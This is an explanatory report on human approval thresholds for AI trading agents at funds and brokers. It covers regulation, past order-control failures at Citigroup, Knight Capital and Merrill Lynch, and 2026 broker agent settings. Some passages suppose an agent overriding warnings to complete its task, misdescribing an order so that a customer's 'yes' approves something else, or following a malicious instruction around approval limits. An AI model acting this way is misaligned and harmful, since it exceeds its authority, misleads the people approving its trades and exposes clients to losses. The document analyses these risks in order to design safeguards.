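The company that manages a US fund is usually an investment adviser, which owes its clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. These duties include giving advice in the client's best interest and seeking the best execution when it chooses the broker. The SEC requires registered advisers to adopt and implement written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

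The broker checks whether an order is within its limits, but the adviser has to consider whether the trade is right for the client. If the fund's mandate excludes defence companies and the engineering company makes missiles, the $10 million order can pass every check at the broker and still put the adviser in breach. A $50,000 order in the same stock would also be a breach, but it would be too small for any sensible size threshold to hold it for human approval.

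These duties don't specify who must approve a trade within the adviser's firm. A record of the portfolio manager's review of an order may help the adviser show that it took care, but her approval doesn't make an unsuitable trade suitable. If the client has kept the final say over the account, however, the adviser needs the client's consent to each trade, however small, and the portfolio manager can't give it on the client's behalf.

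Advisers shouldn't expect detailed instructions on AI soon. Jarvis (2026) reported for Law360 that the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said that guidance might come "too limited and too late".

### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA's several statements on generative AI are mostly descriptive. In July 2025 it published a catalogue of how its member firms use the technology. FINRA's *GenAI*, written for its 2026 programme, adds a section on agents and reports that members still use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them.

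In this section, FINRA suggests that firms consider "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight protocols or practices". This is the closest FINRA comes to addressing review thresholds, and it leaves firms to decide where a person should step in and for which orders. FINRA also suggests tracking what agents do and restricting what they can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. Those records would let a firm reconstruct what the portfolio manager was shown when she approved an order.

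Ruppert says his post creates no new legal requirements or interpretations of existing ones. The binding requirement comes from an older rule, FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires each member to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA applies its rules the same way whatever technology a firm uses. The statements may still matter in a dispute, because FINRA has warned in writing that agents may act beyond the authority their users intended. A broker that let an agent trade with no limits would therefore find it hard to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

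### The United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* shows the UK version taking effect on December 31, 2020, with the same price collars and wording on "uncommonly large" orders. The UK has been moving inherited EU law into its regulators' own rulebooks, so a firm should check the current text before relying on an article number. ESMA's briefing has no official standing in the UK, but a firm that trades in both places may find it simplest to follow the briefing in both.

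Two regulators apply the UK rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and the largest investment firms. The PRA's 2018 supervisory statement on algorithmic trading sets out its expectations for governance, the approval and testing of algorithms, inventories of them and risk controls. The statement also covers products outside RTS 6, such as spot foreign exchange. The approval applies to an algorithm before the firm uses it, as in Article 5 of RTS 6, and not to individual orders.

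In 2025 the FCA reviewed the algorithmic trading controls of firms that trade with their own money. Such reviews compare firms' practices with existing rules and don't add new ones. These firms also differ from the example fund because they don't manage clients' portfolios.

On October 30, 2026, the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators issued a statement through their joint forum, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). Its main message, according to Poultney (2026), was that organisations that deploy AI agents remain responsible for them under existing law. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), it also asks businesses to think about how people give an agent permission to act and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Both questions arise when a private investor connects an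 agent to a brokerage account, but the statement is a poor guide for a fund because it concerns personal agents, which act for consumers, and not trading desks.

The FCA followed on November 24 with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms and technology companies that apply more directly to trading. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A company that sells such an agent may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns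 Financial Firms*. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks, and they stay responsible even when the agent comes from a vendor.

A senior manager could use a review threshold as part of the evidence for those reasonable steps. The evidence would be weak if the manager couldn't explain why the threshold is $5 million or what happens to orders below it.

British regulators seem uneasy about removing people altogether. The foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, which deals with retail finance, says full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". This is a prediction about how the rules and public opinion will receive it, not a ban. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's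 *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results describe only those firms and cover all financial services, so they don't show how many firms let agents trade.

Legal 500 also reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Depending on how the FCA defines a near miss, a firm may have to report an erroneous order even if its review threshold worked and the fund lost nothing. This could happen, for example, when a portfolio manager rejects a $100 million order that should have been for $10 million.

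### The legal effect of choosing a threshold

A firm that voluntarily adopts a review threshold still takes on obligations. Under RTS 6, an investment firm must validate its "governance, accountability and approval framework" every year. A rule that the portfolio manager approves orders above $5 million would belong in that review. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. If the trading desk raised the threshold to $20 million because the approval queue was too long, the report should record who agreed to the change and why.

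The US compliance rule similarly requires advisers to "implement" their own policies. If an adviser's compliance manual requires approval above $5 million and its software releases a $7 million order without approval, the adviser may have breached the rule, even though no law required the threshold and the trade made money. A higher threshold that the portfolio manager can apply every day would be safer than a lower one that she has to waive whenever she is busy.

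## How order controls failed at Citigroup, Knight Capital and other firms

Regulators let firms set most of their own limits, so a firm can have many controls and still let a disastrous order through. The best-documented failures happened at Citigroup, Knight Capital and Merrill Lynch, and in a futures sale during the US "flash crash" of May 2010. People or conventional software placed the orders in these cases, not AI agents. But an agent's orders pass through the same kinds of order systems, algorithms and alerts, so many of the same faults could affect them. The cases are weaker evidence of how often human approval works, because regulators investigate errors that reach the market and seldom hear about those that somebody caught.

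### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup's London broker-dealer received a request to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to hedge part of the bank's European exposure by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), PTE accepted either the basket's dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

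A missing price then hid the mistake. The trader checked the basket's size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, PTE used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a warning window opened with 711 messages. It showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among the messages and describes the rest as soft blocks. A single click was enough to override all the soft blocks, because the messages appeared in one pop-up, not 711 as Fortune reported. The hard blocks applied to any order in a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and they cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion.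 One order could exceed both limits, which may be why there were more hard-block messages than cancelled orders.

The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override. One soft warning should have been especially useful, because it applied to any basket worth more than $100 million in total. But PTE could not calculate that total without the missing market data. The message said only that it could not find the figure, and it was at the bottom of the list.

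One more window, titled "Final Trade Confirmation", did show the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion. That was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell, but the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sends the rest to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
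| Execution system does not accept some | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm begins to work on the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspend orders during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Market buys shares before the trader cancels | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The middle rows show why accounts of the case give different totals. The PRA's figure of $196 billion is the value of the orders that left PTE. The execution system, CitiSmart, did not accept seven of those orders because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. The remaining $189 billion went to the algorithm, according to the FCA.

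The algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so the full amount never reached the market. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

Two teams at Citigroup could have raised the alarm. The team that usually monitored the desk's algorithmic orders was on leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 8:48 a.m. Within six seconds, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for every order above $25 million. The covering desk did not escalate them. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the newswires for the cause. The other team watched for disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. It sent an email about the other eight at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours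 later.

The trader found the error partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade and later paid fines of £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

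### What approval would have changed at Citigroup

A bank's trading desk has no portfolio manager, so the closest equivalent would have been a second person who knew the hedge was supposed to be $58 million. That person would probably have stopped a request to sell $196 billion. The trader also knew the intended size, but clicked "OK" just after checking a field that seemed to confirm it. Someone who had not entered the order would have had less reason to assume it was right.

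The timing of the approval would have mattered too. If a manager had approved the plan to "sell $58 million of European shares" before the trader typed anything, the plan would have been sound, but the approval would not have caught the mistake in entering the order. The same applies when a portfolio manager approves an agent's idea and software calculates the order afterwards. She needs to see the order as the software will send it.

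The approver also needs the correct order value. Suppose Citigroup had required a second person to approve baskets above $100 million, and the approval software had read the value from the faulty field. That value was −58,000,000, which is below the threshold, so the software would have released the basket without requesting approval. An approval system should therefore hold any order whose value it cannot calculate.

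A hard block would have been more dependable than either person. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket from 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would have done the same, but Citigroup applied that block only to orders sent straight to trading venues, not to those sent through CitiSmart. London added both blocks on May 13, eleven days after the error.

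But $4 billion is almost 70 times the intended trade, so the new block on total value would not have stopped the basket if the trader had added a zero and entered $580 million. A hard block must be set above the largest basket that the desk might legitimately trade, so it cannot catch smaller mistakes. Human approval is most useful for orders that are unusual but below the hard block.

An AI agent could easily repeat the original error by entering a dollar amount in a field meant for shares. It could read all 711 warnings in seconds, which the trader did not do, but this would help only if it then cancelled the order instead of overriding the warnings to complete its task. Soft warnings should therefore still go to a person.

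Citigroup had reasons to distrust its warning window well before 2022. In November 2020 a trader hedging a $12.5 million purchase closed a warning that price limits would apply to some of the orders. The warning was accurate. A software change had added the limits by mistake, and they held up the trade. According to the PRA, the trader explained that such warnings appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors also found that year that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Managers could have used a record of those overrides to see which warnings traders routinely ignored, and a firm can keep the same kind of record for its approval requests.

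### Citigroup's 2018 approval rule

Four years before the $444 billion basket, a smaller error led Citigroup to require a senior person's approval for one type of order. In May 2018 a client wanted to move its shares in three companies from a rival bank to Citigroup, which planned to do this by buying and selling the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The client held 3,516,027 shares in one of the companies, about one and a half times that company's average daily volume (ADV). The trader entered the orders "At Market Price", with no price limit.

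The exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale of those shares because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. The desk that handled rejections saw only the rejected purchase. Its staff split the purchase into two orders and sent the first, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. The second missed the auction, and they did not see the rejected sale until the auction was over. Citigroup had meant to buy and sell equal amounts, but it had bought 2 million shares with no price limit and sold none. Its purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

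The staff had little chance of understanding what they were looking at, because the trader had not told them that the purchase and the sale belonged together and their screen did not link the two. The screen also did not rank alerts by size, so the staff worked through them in sequence.

In June 2018 Citigroup told the PRA that it was removing the option to trade "At Market Price" unless a senior trading desk head had approved it beforehand. This is a direct precedent for a review threshold, because it required senior approval for a type of order that could do unusual damage. The rule applied to orders without a price limit, whatever their value. It is unclear how often desk heads refused permission, so the rule is not evidence that such a threshold works.

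A portfolio manager's approval of the original transfer would not have prevented the loss, because the transfer was sound, but approval of the revised order might have. A desk head who saw an order to buy 2 million shares at any price could have requested a limit or asked where the matching sale was. With the auction about to close, there might not have been time to find out, but a delay would have done little harm here. If the purchase had also missed the auction, the client's transfer would have had to wait, but Citigroup would have avoided the unwanted position.

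An agent could make the same mistake as Citigroup's staff, because splitting an order is an obvious way to finish the task when an exchange rejects it for being too large. A firm that uses an agent should treat the revised order as new, even if the portfolio manager has approved the original, and show her any other order that the revised one depends on.

The bank's equity derivatives traders also broke an approval rule that they did not know existed. They needed a risk committee's permission to change the maximum size of the price quotes that one system sent to clients. Between January 2020 and February 2021 they made about 985 changes without permission, including 31 increases, and the software evidently did not stop them. A review threshold can fail in the same way if the software lets the trading desk change it.

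### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router received parent orders from other Knight systems and sent child orders to trading venues. The router's servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

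The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a faulty router update that Knight made for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from July 27, 2012, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the eighth server, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer received a signal to stop.

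From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then received 212 small retail orders and kept sending child orders for each one. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion, and lost more than $460 million.

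Senior employees at Knight saw large positions building up in an account that had a limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool could not stop orders, did not display the limit and did not send automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made Power Peg start on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

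Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement case under the market access rule, the SEC (2013) announced.

A portfolio manager's approval would not have prevented this. The 212 customer orders were genuine and small, and the fault arose after the point at which anyone would have approved them. A person could not have approved the child orders, because Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second. A size threshold would not have caught them either, since the average trade was only about 100 shares.

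A person could have prevented Knight's loss with a simple double-check of the software installation, which the SEC concluded could have revealed the missed server. Once trading had begun, Knight needed automatic controls, but it did not adequately compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it, and it had no firm-wide exposure limit that would have stopped new orders.

Citigroup had a similar fault in May 2021. While executing a client's order, its router began generating about 600 child orders a second, and it had produced 1,066,493 by the time anyone stopped it. Earlier that year, the business had asked technicians to switch off some checks that another system already performed. A software bug also disabled the control that detected duplicate orders. Without alerts from that control, the staff monitoring the algorithm noticed nothing, and the exchange spotted the problem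 at 2:27 p.m.

The technicians sought approval from the electronic execution desk before cancelling the order, and they had finished by 2:45. It is unclear how much of those 18 minutes they spent waiting for approval. Even so, a firm that requires approval to send an order should let its staff stop one without approval.

An AI agent can also repeat an order by mistake. Suppose a portfolio manager approves the purchase of 200,000 shares, but the broker's confirmation arrives late, so the agent treats the order as failed and sends it again. Both orders may go through if the software recorded her approval without the number of shares. Recording the number lets the software subtract what the fund has already ordered and reject the second request.

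### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch set some of its order limits so high that they were useless. For a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or 63 times the normal daily volume, according to the SEC (2016). Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares. After the SEC began its investigation, Merrill cut those limits to 50,000 shares.

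The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Shares of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys each fell 99%, and in 2013 Google's fell almost 3% in less than a second, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC fines Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for lapses causing mini-flash crashes* (2016). Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million. It paid another $3 million to six stock exchanges, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016).

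Merrill Lynch's orders were supposed to pass through four controls, including a limit on the number of shares in a single order, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, so the number of controls was not the problem. But a share limit does little if the firm sets it without considering the stock's average daily volume.

Whether a portfolio manager's approval would have stopped such orders depends on what triggered the review. Suppose the thinly traded stock costs $10, and a portfolio manager's agent mistakenly orders 400,000 shares, worth $4 million and equal to five days' trading. If her fund reviews only orders above $5 million, she never sees it. A threshold based on ADV would hold the order for her review, and she could see at once that it was far too large for the stock.

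A well-chosen limit can become ineffective if nobody reviews it. CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. It did not review the setting again until after the May 2022 error, during which the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the error.

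Trading agents make outdated limits more likely, because they can move into new markets without a person deciding it. A firm might set its limits while the agent trades only shares in the largest US companies. If the agent later starts trading small companies because it finds more promising news about them, the old limits will apply to stocks with a hundredth of the trading volume.

### The futures sale of May 6, 2010

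On May 6, 2010, US stock indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reproduces the summary of *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company, identified by Mother Jones (2010) as Waddell & Reed Financial, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, valued the contracts at more than $4 billion. The sale was a hedge for shares the company already held. The company's trader could have arranged a block trade, given the order to a broker or managed the sale personally, but chose an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's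 *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

The trouble came from the trader's instructions to the algorithm, which were to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Volume was a misleading guide that afternoon to how much the market could absorb, though it is normally a reasonable one. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They built up a position of about 3,300 contracts and then aggressively sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

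Resales like these add to volume without bringing in anyone who wants to keep the contracts. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm's sales target for the next minute is 900. If traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the target rises to 2,700, although there may be no new demand. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

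The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time, the algorithm took account of price and time as well as volume, and people handled some of the trading. The first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell, about 250 a minute, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. On May 6 the company sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes, at least 2,500 a minute. The comparison shows how much the instructions could change the speed of a sale, though it is not a controlled test because the market was far more volatile in May.

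The sale was probably not the only cause of the crash. Chilton said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a growing shortage of buyers. The 75,000 contracts made up only about 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day.

A portfolio manager asked to approve this trade would almost certainly have approved it. The company wanted the hedge, the size was correct, and it had made a similar sale before. Even a threshold based on ADV might not have held the order, since 1.3% of a day's volume is modest. The manager could have helped only if the request had included the execution instructions and she had understood their effect in a falling market.

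If she had insisted that the algorithm stop selling once the price fell by more than 2%, the company would have put less pressure on the market. But it would have lacked part of its hedge just as the market was falling and it needed the protection. It is better for someone to make this choice before the order goes out than to leave it to an algorithm with no price limit.

Citigroup's 2018 rule applied to orders without a price limit, whatever their size, so an order like this would have gone to a senior desk head. A firm could extend that rule to any setting that controls how quickly an AI agent trades or what price it accepts. Otherwise, a portfolio manager could approve an agent's sensible, convincingly argued hedge without approving its decision to complete the sale in 20 minutes.

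## What brokers and funds ask a person to approve

In the first half of 2026, at least ten brokers and trading-platform companies connected AI agents to private investors' live accounts. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) divides the launches into three groups. Some agents can only read an account, some draft orders for the customer to approve, and some trade on their own in a separate account, but none can withdraw money.

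Brokers publish their approval settings because customers have to choose them. A fund has less reason to publish its review threshold, because an attacker who knew it could keep fraudulent orders small enough to avoid review.

### How brokers' settings differ

Interactive Brokers has some of the strictest approval rules. Since June 1, every order from a connected agent has gone to a review tab, where the customer must approve it.

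Robinhood appears to have become stricter about approval since its launch. In May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would show customers an order before placing it "when appropriate". By October 31, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertised approval of each trade "turned on by default". According to Finder, that default covers Robinhood's own agents, while approvals for outside agents such as Claude were still reaching customers gradually. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told not to ask can trade without confirmation. The main protection left is that the agent can trade only in a separate account, though it can read all of the customer's accounts.

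The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to AI assistants on August 25. Customers must approve every trade and confirm the information on its costs and risks. The bank asks for two-factor authentication when a customer connects an assistant and "at regular intervals" afterwards, but not necessarily for each trade (Scalable Capital, 2026).

Bitpanda, an Austrian trading platform, promises on a help page from November that its assistant trades only when the customer confirms. But in its August announcement, Bitpanda (2026) also accepts consent given in advance for later orders. The two statements are compatible only if advance consent counts as confirmation, and a customer who reads only the help page could easily expect to see every order.

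Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, relies more on limits. When it launched its service on June 11, it promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size. Its later documentation describes one maximum for each order and another for any 24-hour period, and the agent can trade within these limits.

At eToro, the agent trades in a portfolio that the customer funds with at least $200. The customer approves each trade unless they choose regular rebalancing, which returns each holding to a chosen percentage of the portfolio. At Public, a US broker, the company's own agent proposes automated workflows, and the customer approves each one before it goes live.

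| Broker and date of information | What the customer approves | Can later orders skip approval? | What still limits the agent | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, August–October 2026 | Each trade, by default | Yes, if the customer chooses | Money in the separate account | Customer |
| Scalable Capital, August–October 2026 | Each trade and savings plan | No, according to the bank | Permission level; no withdrawals | Customer |
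| Bitpanda, July–November 2026 | Each order, or later orders in advance | Yes, with advance consent | Optional daily limits on buying and selling | Customer |
| Coinbase, June–August 2026; limits undated | The agent's permissions | Yes, within the limits | Limits per order and per 24 hours; no withdrawals | Customer |
| eToro, February–March 2026; approval rule undated | Each trade, by default | Yes, for regular rebalancing | Money in the agent's portfolio | Customer, by implication |
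| Public, June–August 2026 | Each workflow or agent | Apparently, once it is live | The agent acts only within the brokerage account | Customer |

None of the settings in the table works like the example fund's $5 million threshold. Robinhood's approval setting covers every trade or none, and Coinbase's software rejects an order above the limit instead of asking the customer to approve it. A Coinbase customer could get a similar result by setting the agent's limit at $500 and placing any larger order personally.

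### Whether the agent can get round the approval

An approval rule is more dependable if the broker's software enforces it than if it relies on the agent to ask. eToro instructs the agent to present its planned trades and ask for confirmation, but to skip this step if the user requests recurring rebalancing. Unless eToro's servers also check for a confirmation, an agent that misreads the request can trade without one. A customer who types "keep half of this in technology stocks and rebalance every month" may also not realise that they are giving up approval of each trade.

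Robinhood gives outside agents one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists them separately and mentions no requirement to simulate an order before placing it. The warnings go to the agent, so the customer sees them only if the agent passes them on, whereas the trader at Citigroup had the 711 warnings on screen.

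It is unclear whether Scalable's customers confirm an order in the company's own app or in their conversation with the assistant. If they confirm in the conversation, the assistant could describe the order wrongly and then treat "yes" as approval of the order it actually prepared. Scalable Capital's *MCP & CLI for AI agents* also recommends a command-line tool for automated scripts. If a script can supply the confirmation, the approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the order.

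The limits at Bitpanda and Coinbase are easier to trust because the companies' servers enforce them. In Bitpanda's *MCP Server*, the customer can set separate daily limits for buying and selling on an API key, the credential that lets an agent use the account. These limits are permanent for that key, so even an agent following a malicious instruction can't raise them. A customer who wants a higher limit has to create a new key. A fund could similarly prevent its own trading desk from changing its review threshold.

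Coinbase checks edited orders as well as new ones. Otherwise an agent could place an order for $100 and then change it to $10,000. Limits never block cancellations, so an agent that has used up its allowance can still withdraw a mistaken order.

Bitpanda's allowance resets once a day, so an agent with a €100 buying limit can spend €100 just before the reset and €100 again just after it. Coinbase prevents this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours. A fund that limits its agent's daily trading would face the same choice, but with millions of dollars at stake.

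### Approving many orders in advance

Advance consent is reasonable when the customer can tell what it will lead to. Coinbase gives the example of an agent that buys $20 of the cryptocurrency ether every day for two weeks. The customer knows the agent will make 14 purchases, which cost $280 in total. Approving each one separately would take more effort and tell the customer little new.

In a less predictable example from Robinhood, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time the price falls by at least 2% in a day. If that happens 15 times in a quarter, the agent puts $1,500 into a falling stock. The customer never agreed to that total, even though each purchase follows their instruction.

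eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* goes further and suggests agents that respond to earnings releases or sentiment scores. A customer who agrees to this may not know how often the agent will trade, or whether it will buy or sell. To make such consent meaningful, the customer would need to set a total amount, an end date and a list of permitted securities.

The dollar size of a trade can also change after the customer agrees to an advance instruction. eToro's agent accepts percentages for individual positions but not dollar amounts. An instruction to put 10% of the portfolio into Apple means $20 in a $200 portfolio and $2,000 in a $20,000 one. A customer who adds money later therefore increases the size of trades that the agent may be able to make without asking again.

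### Who bears the loss

The brokers leave nearly all of the risk with the customer. Under the API terms of Bitpanda (2026), dated July 14, any request with a valid key counts as the customer's own, even if an AI agent misunderstood what the customer wanted. Suppose a customer asks an agent to sell €100 of a coin that costs €50, and the agent sells 100 coins for €5,000. That order would still count as the customer's. A €100 daily limit on selling would have stopped it.

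Robinhood states that it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. Its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which may help settle a dispute, but Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. In its terms of February 17, eToro (2026) reserves the right to monitor agents but accepts no obligation to do so. In a risk notice published in March, eToro (2026) warns that automated strategies can cause "rapid and substantial losses".

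The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers US investors for up to $500,000 when a brokerage fails and customers' assets go missing, according to Finder's comparison in Boston 25 News. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade that an AI agent placed by mistake.

These terms decide who pays for a bad trade, but they don't remove a US broker's duty under the market access rule to check orders. A broker that isn't liable for an agent's poor choice of stock can still break the law by letting through an order that exceeds the customer's credit limit.

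### The argument over optional approval

Brokers argue that customers should be able to decide how much freedom to give an agent with their own money. An agent can watch the market while its owner is asleep, but an order that needs approval has to wait until morning. Coinbase compares its limits to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, since the customer knows in advance the most they can lose. Coinbase's Murr said fear of an AI that "goes rogue" partly motivated the safeguards, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots*.

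Customers may not be risking much so far. Robinhood's Abhishek Fatehpuria told The Information that they mostly use the accounts to experiment, and that some appear to use them more for research than for trading. This is the company's own description of its customers, and it includes no figures for their losses.

Scalable's co-chief executive Erik Podzuweit expects agents to improve returns on average but acknowledges that this remains to be seen, according to Sims in *German broker Scalable opens investment platform to major AI chatbots*.

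A test by the investment firm Elm Wealth gives customers a reason to keep some control over trade size. Its researchers showed four AI models old front pages of the Wall Street Journal and had them trade without seeing how markets had reacted. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reports that Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions, ChatGPT in 63%, Grok in 51% and Gemini in 43%. The models may have remembered some of the market moves from their training, which would make their forecasts look better than they were.

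The same models took far too much risk. Their average stock positions ranged from 7 to 12 times their capital. A 9% market move against a position of 7 times capital loses 63% of the capital, and at 12 times it loses 108%, more than the account holds. The US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. An ordinary brokerage account wouldn't allow so much borrowing, but the fact that an agent can predict direction well and still choose position sizes badly is a strong argument for limits that the agent can't change.

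Some US lawmakers doubt that the existing rules are clear enough. In June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about brokers' AI agents. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they raised concerns about investor protection, market integrity and the accountability of AI developers. They also asked who is responsible when the agent makes the decision, and whether a broker still has its obligations when another company's AI places the trade. As of late August, Finder knew of no reported public reply from the SEC.

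Optional approval makes those questions harder to answer. If a customer approves a specific purchase, there is at least a record that a person chose it. If the customer has turned approval off and the broker doesn't monitor the agent, the trade may go out without anyone looking at it.

### Customers and portfolio managers

A private investor who approves a trade is usually risking their own money, so they may put $500 into a speculative stock just because they find it exciting. A portfolio manager is mostly risking other people's money, and she can't approve the same purchase for a client just because the agent's argument appeals to her. Bitpanda's terms place responsibility on the customer, but a portfolio manager's approval doesn't transfer it to her client.

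The investor and the portfolio manager also know different things. The investor knows when they will need the money and how much they can afford to lose, but may be unable to judge a claim about a company's earnings. The portfolio manager should be able to judge the claim and see how the trade fits with the fund's other holdings, and she must know what the fund's mandate allows. A screen that shows only the stock, the amount and the agent's reason may be enough for a small personal trade, but it leaves out much of what she needs.

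Order size makes the biggest practical difference. In the thinly traded stock from the earlier example, a private investor's $500 order is 0.0025% of a day's trading, so its market impact is negligible. The fund's $10 million order is half a day's trading, so the portfolio manager has to consider market impact even if the agent is right about the company.

The brokers' products are therefore a better guide to how software can enforce a limit than to what a portfolio manager should review. She might sensibly let an agent make a $50,000 purchase without approval, even if a private account would require it, because $50,000 is 0.01% of her fund but could be a private investor's savings.

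### What approval can mean inside a fund

Human approval at a fund may mean approving a strategy or approving each order. At one fund, an investment committee might approve a research agent's idea of buying shares in companies that win large government contracts, and leave ordinary software to place the trades. At another, the agent might draft each order for the portfolio manager to approve.

Both funds could accurately say that people approve the AI's proposals. A client who hears this should therefore ask whether anyone sees the final number of shares and whether the agent can change it after approval.

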